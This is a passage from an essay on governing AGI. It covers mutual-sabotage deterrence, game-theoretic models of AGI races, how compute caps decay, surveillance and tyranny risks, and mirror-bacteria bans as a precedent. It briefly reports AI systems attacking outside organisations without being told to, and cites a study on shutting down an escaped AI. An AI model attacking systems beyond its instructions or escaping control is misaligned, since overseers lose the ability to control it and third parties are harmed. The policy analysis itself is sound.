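A rival could back down at any step. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer civilians. They also want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, and to avoid hardening their own projects against sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threats to lead eventually to inspections, because wary rivals won't accept limits that nobody can enforce. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a state racing to stay ahead has to speed up its own dangerous work, whereas mutual deterrence slows both sides.

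The comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring than MAIM's name suggests. MAD is fairly stable because neither side can destroy all the other's missiles in a first strike, so a government that sees something alarming can wait and check and still be able to retaliate. Under MAIM, a government has to attack before its rival succeeds, and the opportunity may not last. Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, therefore thinks that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, and he proposes an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They find that MAIM lacks four, including an unmistakable trigger and clear warning of an attack, and may lack the other three.

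Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM resembles American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme more than it resembles MAD. It doesn't depend on retaliation, and it doesn't matter much whether a state can tell who attacked it, because a project that keeps breaking down is discouraging either way. This answers the attribution problem well, but governments still don't have the option of waiting.

### Knowing when to attack

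A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is a very large number of AIs engineering the next generation of AI without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Developers would also approach the line gradually. A model trained to be better at programming is probably better at AI research too, so a company could get most of the way there through ordinary commercial work, and no single step would seem to justify an attack.

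Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They add that red lines can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive an attack would have to be. But a vague red line helps a state that wants to advance gradually, because automating slightly more of a company's research each month is harder to notice than the sudden loss of a power grid.

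Even a clear line is useless if nobody can see a rival cross it. Satellites can spot data centres but not new algorithms, which Jason Ross Arnold argues may matter as much as chips (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025). Senior American policymakers said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A government could also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that China was about to build superintelligence.

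False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. To take invented numbers, suppose that in any given year there is a 2% chance that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence. Intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 90% of the time, and would wrongly report one in 10% of the years without a bid. When they raise the alarm, the chance that it is real is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.10} \approx 0.16$$

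A government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong about five times out of six.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand them. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that spying could provide this information without inspections, but Arnold notes that a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

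### Whether sabotage would work

In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects but only slowed them down. A developer whose training run has been corrupted can go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Cutting the electricity might not achieve much either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of how American officials might shut down an escaped AI, found that on-site backup generators or batteries kept data centres running in two recent cases when the grid connection failed.

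Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers might also make projects harder to attack by spreading training across many sites or hiding it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this would take time and money, and that a state that did it anyway would reveal its intentions. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a regime based on sabotage needs security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let rival governments in. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if defences improved until only missiles worked, rivals could no longer start with milder forms of sabotage, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

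Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could be useful even if it doesn't stop superintelligence, because it could slow a rival down or push it towards less risky methods. But if AGI can never be safe, every successful attack only delays development until another attack is needed, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last indefinitely.

A proof of impossibility would also change the purpose of the threats. MAIM is mainly meant to preserve the balance of power, so it is directed at a state that tries to get superintelligence *alone*. One of its defenders, replying to Wildeford and Delaney online, pointed out that stealing a rival's model counts as sabotage because it narrows the gap. But if nobody can control superintelligence, two states that have it are no safer than one, and theft makes matters worse. Governments would have to threaten any project that came close to building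 it, including a joint one.

### Escalation

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and then their threat to sabotage American projects wouldn't be credible. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

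Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the tensions the critics describe come from the race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would make the race less dangerous by giving both sides a shared understanding of which actions lead to which consequences. They may be right that a race would cause these tensions even without MAIM. But a doctrine that treats cyberattacks as an ordinary way to send a message will lead to more of them, and some will go wrong.

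Events in 2026 have made this worse. AI systems from several companies have attacked outside organisations without being told to, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese data centre by accident, the Chinese government might well take it for the first step in a deliberate escalation. The planned US-China incident channel could help, if the Chinese government believed the American explanation.

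Two proposals from RAND would remove the vulnerability that MAIM relies on. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to harden and disperse those projects so that an attack would achieve little. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side could dominate the other. He also thought neither government was yet behaving as MAIM predicts. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, and say that their strategy doesn't restrict progress towards AGI. Both proposals seem better than MAIM at preventing a war. But they would leave both countries free to build AGI, which would still end in catastrophe if AGI can't be made safe.

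MIRI's essay instead proposes earlier red lines, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Governments can see these, and an attack at that stage would come long before a dangerous model existed. But people would wait longer for some of the other benefits of advanced AI. A proof that AGI can never be safe would strengthen the case for earlier red lines, since there would be no safe version of AGI to wait for.

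### What a proof would do to a race

Sabotage discourages a state from building AGI by making the attempt more likely to fail, while a proof that AGI is dangerous could discourage it by making success less attractive. A game in which two states each decide whether to build AGI can illustrate this. RAND has published a more elaborate model of a similar trade-off between the advantage of being first and the risks.

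A state gains $W$ if it wins the race and loses $L$ if its rival wins. With probability $p$ there is a catastrophe instead, which costs each state $D$. If both build, each is equally likely to win, and if neither builds, nothing changes. Against a rival that holds back, building is worth $(1-p)W - pD$, so it pays only if

$$p < \frac{W}{W+D}$$

With $W=10$ and $D=100$, the threshold is about 9%.

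If the rival does build, the catastrophe is equally likely whatever the state does, and the state can affect only who wins if no catastrophe happens. Building is therefore the better choice for any $p$ below 1, unless joining the race makes a catastrophe more likely, for instance because both sides cut corners. The table gives one state's expected result in four cases, with $L$ also set at 10. If both states hold back, the result is always 0.

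| Risk if one builds / if both build | It builds alone | Its rival builds alone | Both build | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% / 20% | −12 | −28 | −20 | Assurance problem |
| 5% / 20% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −20 | Chicken |
| 20% / 30% | −12 | −28 | −30 | Holding back is always better |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by building, no matter what the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. A proof that raised the risk from 5% to 20% would move the states from the first row to the second. Neither would then want to build if the other held back, but each would want to build if the other did, so they could still race because each expected the other to.

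How much trust would they need? When $L$ equals $W$ and joining doesn't raise the risk, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than

$$\frac{(1-p)W}{pD}$$

That comes to 90% when the risk is 10%, 40% when it is 20%, and 10% when it is 50%. So the more dangerous AGI is, the less the states have to trust each other. Inspectors would also have an easier job, because in an assurance problem they mostly have to convince each state that the other isn't building AGI, while in a prisoner's dilemma they have to catch states that want to cheat.

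In this calculation, it doesn't matter why the rival fails to build. At a risk of 20%, a 40% chance that sabotage would permanently stop the rival's project counts the same as a 40% chance that the rival holds back voluntarily, leaving aside the danger of war. This is probably the strongest argument for MAIM after a proof, but it would be much weaker if sabotage only caused delays.

The third row may be closer to how people talk about the race now. Kluth's column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares it to chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A state in this position would build if it thought its rival would give way, but would give way itself if it were sure its rival would build. Each therefore has a reason to look reckless. A proof would remove that reason if it put the risk of building alone above the threshold, as in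 the fourth row.

Some estimates are already near the threshold. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in a race would accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who reportedly set his limit at about a three-in-a-million chance that a nuclear explosion would destroy the Earth.

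The kind of proof matters too. A proof that nobody can guarantee safety would not change $p$. A proof that the risk cannot be reduced below some minimum would rule out a return to the first row if that minimum were 20%, but a minimum of 1% would leave the states in a prisoner's dilemma. Even a proof of eventual catastrophe might not stop a state from building, because the winner could enjoy its gains first. In the example, a government that gave a distant catastrophe less than a tenth of its full weight would still build alone, even knowing that the catastrophe was certain.

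### When the only choice is how carefully to build

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race in which no team can opt out. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. More safety makes a team slower, and the team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

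If there are two teams and they know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford a safety level of only

$$\frac{\text{lead}}{\text{enmity}}$$

up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, its rival would find it worthwhile to take less care and overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity cuts it to 40%. A proof that safety can never exceed 0.9 would change neither figure, because competition has already pushed safety well below that. The proof can help only if the teams are able to stop.

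Armstrong and his co-authors were also surprised to find that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This complicates the case for MAIM, which needs rivals to watch each other's progress, although the model doesn't include the option for a team that has fallen behind to sabotage the leader. In the two-state game, by contrast, learning how dangerous AGI is can give both sides a reason to stop.

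### Believing a rival's proof

A proof of the risk helps only if it convinces both states, because a government that accepts it alone might still build. Suppose one government accepts a proof that the risk is 20% and its rival still thinks it is 5%. The rival will build whatever happens, and the first government then has an expected result of −20 if it also builds and −28 if it does not.

Two governments that both accept the proof could also race. Each might see only a 30% chance that the other has accepted it, and expect the other to build if it hasn't. Each would then fall short of the 40% confidence it needs to hold back. To avoid this, they need common knowledge, which means that each accepts the proof, knows that the other does, knows that the other knows this, and so on. They would need less common knowledge if the proof were very strong. At a risk of 50%, even a 30% chance that the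 other had accepted the proof would be enough for each to hold back.

Governments have good reasons to distrust a proof from a rival, since a country would like its competitors to stop whether it is ahead or behind. In September 2026 the US government distrusted warnings even from American companies. Donald Trump spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China, and Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, saw the requests as a way for leading firms to escape competition. The US government would presumably distrust a proof from Beijing even more.

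A proof has an advantage over a warning because nobody has to trust its writer. American mathematicians could check a Chinese proof line by line, or have a computer check it. But checking the proof can't settle whether its definitions of "safe" and "AGI" fit the real world. An American official who wanted to go on building could accept every line and still argue that the proof doesn't apply to the systems being built.

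A government that published a proof would be more convincing if it also stopped building AGI and others could verify the halt. It would be better still if the two governments agreed on definitions before anyone had a proof and appointed a joint panel to examine any proposed proof in public. Each would then know what the other's experts had concluded. This might be easier to agree on than inspections, since checking mathematics doesn't require either side to open its data centres.

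## Keeping a ban in force indefinitely

Suppose both governments accept the proof and stop developing AGI. A pause only has to last until researchers solve the problem, but a ban justified by impossibility has to last for as long as anyone could build AGI. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, the ban's risk of failing could be only about one in 10,000 each year. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asked what people would have to do to live safely with a technology that is too dangerous to use and that they can't forget.

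### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks luck is the reason people haven't drawn one yet, and that they can't put a ball back once they've drawn it.

His main example is an imagined history in which atomic bombs are easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough, any science student could have destroyed a city. Governments couldn't have removed all the glass, and if they had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to work out why.

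Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question.

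He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Atomic bombs made from glass and metal |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain from doing something devastating | A nuclear standoff in which striking first is safe |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
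| 0 | Everyone proceeds in good faith, and the technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Bostrom classifies a race to superintelligence as Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to somebody less careful. But unsafe AGI could belong to any of the four types. If nobody had found the proof, it would be Type 0, since even governments that cooperated perfectly might misjudge the risk and build it. Landry and Ellen's self-sustaining machinery could be Type 2b if thousands of companies each automated a little more of the economy. If AGI became cheap enough for a small group to build, it would be Type 1. A ban would then have to stop everybody, whereas today it would mostly have to stop a few companies and states.

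### How a compute cap decays

Better training methods push AGI towards Type 1. As an illustration, suppose that a dangerous system takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, and that the law caps training runs at 10^24, the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. The cap then has a thousandfold margin. If better methods divide the compute needed by $g$ every year, the margin lasts for

$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln g}$$

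years.

Estimates of $g$ vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a finding that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which makes $g$ about 2.7. It also gives a factor of 3.2 (90% interval 1.5 to 6.75) for the yearly fall in the price of running open models that comes from better algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability and finds rates higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports the widest range of estimates, from 3 to 60.

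The table shows how long it would be before the dangerous training run fitted under the cap. It also shows, separately, how long it would be before someone could complete the run in a year on 16 H100s (the largest cluster the treaty leaves unregistered) running at half speed, and on one gaming card that performs 10^14 operations a second.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fits under the cap | A year on 16 H100s | A year on a gaming card |
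|---|---|---|---|
| 60x | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 6x | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 7.1 years |
| 3x | 6.3 years | 7.6 years | 11.5 years |
| 1.3x | 26 years | 32 years | 48 years |

The bottom row assumes strict limits on research. Nobody has measured how fast methods would improve under such limits, so the row's figure of 1.3 is a guess. Chips are also improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. If gaming cards kept improving at that rate, the 48 years would shrink to about 24.

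These figures could be too pessimistic. They extrapolate from how quickly developers learned to repeat what they had already done, and AGI may not follow the same trend. Efficiency also can't improve forever, but the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the minimum power needed for AGI may be far below what a data centre uses.

Governments could keep lowering the cap, but at a gain of 3x a year, after about 14 years it would have to be lower than the compute used to train AlphaFold, assuming that GPT-4 took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Regulators would then have to exempt the narrow tools that a ban is not meant to cover. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

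He also rates how hard it would be to recover from each way of losing control over AI development. If a state refuses inspections or tampers with the monitoring of its chips, diplomats and engineers can fix the problem. A better algorithm is almost impossible to suppress once people know it, and so is a dangerous model once somebody has trained it. Training might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model, and no government can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

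A ban that lapses can't resume with the margin it had before. With gains of 3x a year, a five-year lapse would use up a factor of 243 of the thousandfold margin, even if nobody built AGI in the meantime. The restored ban would have a factor of about four left, which would last five years under strict research limits.

### Four ways to stabilise the world

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world:

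1. restrict the development of technology;
2. change people's motives, so that hardly anyone wants to do the harmful thing;
3. police individuals well enough to stop them before they act;
4. govern the world well enough to make states cooperate on the gravest matters.

Bostrom thinks that stopping all invention is hopeless, but he supports giving up especially dangerous lines of work, such as a laser method that would make uranium easier to enrich. An AGI ban would also give up a single line of work. He would also have people develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. This gains time, but he says it doesn't solve a lasting problem. If a proof showed that no protection against AGI could ever work, the problem would be permanent.

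Changing motives could help while only a few states can build AGI, since even a small shift in how they regard each other would make a race less likely. It would help much less if anyone could build it. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut a Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because very few such people may be enough to do it. AGI is worse than his easy atomic bomb in this respect, because people who thought the proof was wrong could build it without wanting to do harm. They would probably far outnumber the people who want to blow up a city, and some would be very able.

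That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to suspicious behavior. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would also be necessary, because a single state that declined to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else.

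Bostrom says only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to want such powers. He doesn't judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them, though readers sometimes take his argument for a recommendation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that different dangerous technologies have different antidotes, and that global surveillance isn't the only one. This is true of AGI for now, because inspectors can monitor chips instead of people as long as a dangerous training run needs thousands of chips.

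Once a gaming card is enough to build AGI, as in the last column of the table, a government that wants to enforce the ban has to know what people do on their home computers. Limits on research, which look like the most oppressive part of a ban today, may therefore spare people much worse surveillance in 30 years.

Bostrom also warns that governments couldn't build a reliable surveillance system overnight once they needed it. They could build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". A government that expected research limits to fail would have to decide fairly early whether to build the system, and I would be surprised if many democracies did.

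### Surveillance and tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that measures to prevent a catastrophe could be worse than the catastrophe itself. In a passage from *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that he quoted on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand more. He was particularly frightened that "overblown doomsday worries" might become the excuse for creating one.

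Totalitarian states have so far been short-lived, and Caplan explained part of the reason in an earlier Econlib post (2005). Such a state survives only if each leader hands over to another true believer. While freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to their influence or fall dangerously far behind them. A world government would not face this choice, because there would be no freer countries. Its subjects also could not move abroad, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out.

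An AGI ban doesn't require a world government in this sense. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to settle disputes in which failure would be devastating. Independent countries could share an inspectorate while competing in everything else, so the check that Caplan relies on would survive. *Stable totalitarianism* adds that a totalitarian regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and calls several of the steps involved unlikely. Still, a permanent inspectorate with access to every large computer would make some of those steps easier.

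Building AGI might help tyrants too. Caplan says the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and an obedient AGI that never aged would solve it. But this supports a ban only if people can control AGI, which the proof may rule out.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a permanent ban raises the chance of a lasting world tyranny from 5% to 15%, and that such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The ban then adds ten percentage points of risk, which is worth accepting if AGI has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe but not if it has a 5% chance. Caplan's objection is therefore strong against a ban based on a low minimum risk of catastrophe, but weak against one based on near-certain disaster.

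### The cost of never building

People care about more than survival. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. Bostrom similarly writes that a complete end to invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, which he calls "permanent stagnation".

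A ban on AGI would leave most invention legal, so it would be catastrophic for humanity's potential only if most of that potential depended on AGI. Nobody knows whether it does. Medicine, energy and space travel could advance a long way with human scientists and narrow tools, though perhaps much more slowly.

Works in Progress' *The Risks of Stagnation* makes a more practical argument, that a society which stops growing remains exposed to the dangers it already faces, and that a nuclear war or an environmental disaster will eventually destroy it. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at about one in ten, which leaves roughly 7% for everything else. If that 7% per century stayed constant, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would be a little over half, even without AGI. But the article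 argues that growing wealth will bring safety, because richer people spend more on protecting themselves. A ban on AGI would threaten this source of safety only if ordinary growth stopped as well.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers a much larger loss, estimating that every second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies forgoes at least 100 trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, so that delay would waste less than one percentage point of what they could support.

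By the same arithmetic, a thousand years of delay would be worth a one-in-a-million reduction in risk. So the argument supports even an extremely long pause. A ban that really lasts forever is another matter, because it gives up for good whatever only AGI could provide. Let $f$ be the share of the future's value that depends on AGI, and $r$ the irreducible risk of building it. If people ban AGI, they keep $1-f$ of the value, and if they build it, they can expect $1-r$. Leaving aside every other danger, the ban is better only when

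$$r > f$$

Someone who thinks that 95% of the future's value depends on AGI should then prefer to build it even at a 90% risk of extinction. Most people would find that conclusion monstrous, and it follows only if lives that never begin count as much as lives cut short. Someone who gives no weight to merely possible people can ignore the 100 trillion.

A proof of eventual catastrophe changes the comparison between a permanent ban and building AGI, because AGI would destroy the long future too, unless the catastrophe took millions of years to arrive. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, published by Forethought, makes a related argument that the value of faster progress depends on when humanity's story ends. Delay wastes time if the end comes at a fixed date, such as the death of the sun, but if the end comes from something people build, delay postpones it as well and may lose almost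 nothing.

### Whether people could still change their minds

Defenders of a ban can reply that people can lift a ban but can't reverse extinction. If the proof is wrong, somebody may find the mistake in 50 or 500 years. The ban would then have been a long pause, which *Astronomical Waste* gives even utilitarians a reason to accept. If the proof is right and shows that catastrophe is certain, a good future with AGI was never possible. In either case, the ban gives up much less than it seems to.

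This is a good reply to the argument from astronomical waste, but it overlooks that, under the irreducible-risk reading, the proof can be right and a gamble on AGI could still lead to the glorious future. Waiting wouldn't improve the odds of that gamble.

The reply also depends on later generations being free to lift the ban. A tyrant who used the ban to stay in power would not want to lift it. Even a democratic inspectorate would employ thousands of people whose jobs depended on the danger being real. A review of the proof every 20 years or so, by mathematicians whom the inspectorate doesn't pay, would help.

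Keeping the ban reversible also makes it weaker. To be able to resume development, a society has to preserve chip factories and train people who understand advanced AI, and anyone trying to break the ban would need the same factories and expertise. Dismantling the factories would delay any resumption by decades. That seems acceptable, since delay is far less harmful than extinction, as long as somebody keeps checking the proof.

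### Whether the ban would have to cover brain emulation

Some people hope to reach a flourishing future through whole brain emulation instead. Scientists would scan a human brain in great detail and run a simulation of it on a computer. If this worked, the emulation would think like the person scanned, which would seem to avoid the problem of giving a machine human values.

Emulation wouldn't avoid every impossibility argument. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their argument on deliberation and say that it doesn't rely on particularly human characteristics, so it applies to an emulation as much as to any other AI. It also applies to ordinary people. Society tolerates unpredictable people because one person can do only so much damage before others intervene, but an emulation might not be limited in this way. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about nine hours,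 and its owner could make a million copies.

Landry and Ellen's argument about self-sustaining machinery also applies to emulations, because they would need chips and electricity rather than food and air. A self-sufficient society of emulations might have human values and still have little need for a breathable atmosphere.

A cap on training compute would miss brain emulations, because nobody trains them. The law would have to limit the computers that run them. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain down to the individual electrical spikes of its neurons would take about 10^18 operations a second. That is roughly 1,000 H100s at full speed, well above the 16 that the treaty leaves unregistered. Inspectors could therefore probably find an emulation while chips stayed expensive.

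Neuroscience would be harder to regulate. A detailed map of the brain might help doctors treat dementia, but engineers might also learn from it how to build an AGI that isn't a copy of any particular person. Regulators would face the demarcation problem again, in a field with many more patients waiting for results.

A compromise would allow emulations that run one at a time and at human speed. The American bill of 23 September would arguably permit this already, since such an emulation wouldn't outperform people in most domains. But an owner can change the speed and run more copies, so the compromise would work only if inspectors monitored the computer for as long as the emulation ran.

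## Mirror bacteria and earlier decisions not to build

People have sometimes decided not to build a technology, and those decisions are the best evidence of whether a ban on AGI could work. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for such decisions in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired in April 2000. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics worried him more than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could make them without rare materials. He called for "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

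The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought this much too broad. He accepted only fine-grained relinquishment, in which people would give up a few narrow applications, such as machines that can replicate in the wild, and keep the rest of the field. In 2024 a group of biologists proposed something very similar for their own work.

### What mirror bacteria are

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses only one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror organism would have all of these reversed. None exists, and evolution can't produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

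In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Science, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that somebody might eventually make a mirror bacterium in a laboratory, though they thought this was at least a decade away. Immune systems mostly recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might escape all of them. Adamala and her 37 co-authors couldn't rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people.

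Some of them had wanted to build one. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants for work on mirror cells, worth nearly $4 million in total according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and Adamala shared in them. Ornes (2026) recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* how they changed their minds over about five years. Open Philanthropy, the funder that Ellen wanted to pay for an investigation of AGI's controllability, began in 2019 to fund biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT that included mirror life. Esvelt told David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, about his worries, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman then asked ecologists and immunologists to find the mistake, and none could. One immunologist, Timothy Hand, was unconcerned at first because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when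 he saw that several earlier steps in the immune response depend on handedness.

This is close to the procedure Ellen proposed for AGI, and it cost very little compared with the research it called into question. Consulting people outside their field helped the biologists, since no immunologists attended the 2019 meeting that recommended the grants.

### Why safeguards would not be enough

Adamala and colleagues considered three kinds of protection. Scientists could weaken the bacterium so that it depended on a substance found only in laboratories, but it might evolve out of that dependence, or somebody might make a mistake. They could keep it in a high-security laboratory, but accidents happen there too. They could also prepare drugs, resistant crops and viruses that attack mirror bacteria. These might protect some people and some fields, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem.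 The World Health Organization's technical advisers likewise concluded in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that protecting every species at risk would probably not be possible.

Adamala and colleagues argue that even a perfect laboratory safeguard would not be enough, because once a harmless version of the bacteria existed, somebody else could remove the safeguard, or copy the method and leave it out. Yampolskiy reproduces a similar argument about a safe AGI, whose program somebody could copy and strip of its protections. The biologists' argument is stronger, because a released organism could spread without anyone's help.

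They also found that the world would lose little by not building mirror bacteria. The main use for the bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules, some of which make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make such molecules in other ways.

They therefore recommended that:

- nobody should create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards;
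- regulators should not permit research that aims to create them, and funders should say that they won't pay for it;
- governments should prevent the production of certain essential components, such as a complete mirror genome;
- research on individual mirror molecules, and most research on synthetic cells, should continue without new restrictions.

All of this would apply unless "compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". The condition concerns the danger of the organism itself, and Adamala and colleagues don't offer to reconsider if somebody invents a better safeguard. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would lift their halt on superintelligence once researchers knew how to make it safe. Adamala and colleagues are therefore proposing non-development, with a way out if its factual basis turns out to be wrong. The same approach would suit a ban on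 AGI that rested on a disputed proof.

The scientists who warn against creating mirror life have not proved that it can't be made safe, and they describe their analysis as uncertain. Some of their predictions can't be confirmed without creating the organism, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out. But researchers can test parts of the argument safely. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has listed experiments that wouldn't bring anyone closer to making mirror life, such as checking how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. The centre's first computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work.

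### What institutions have done

Scientific funders acted first. Ornes reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies have said they won't finance research leading to a mirror microbe. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, took the weaker step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" in *Mirror Life* and asked for a global forum to define red lines. The US National Academies held a workshop, but *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) only records its discussions and is not a consensus report.

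The US government has gone furthest. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its existing grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. But according to a footnote, stopping privately funded work would take further legislation, and the policy does not restrict most purely computational research. No binding international ban existed when scientists and officials met in Singapore at the end of September.

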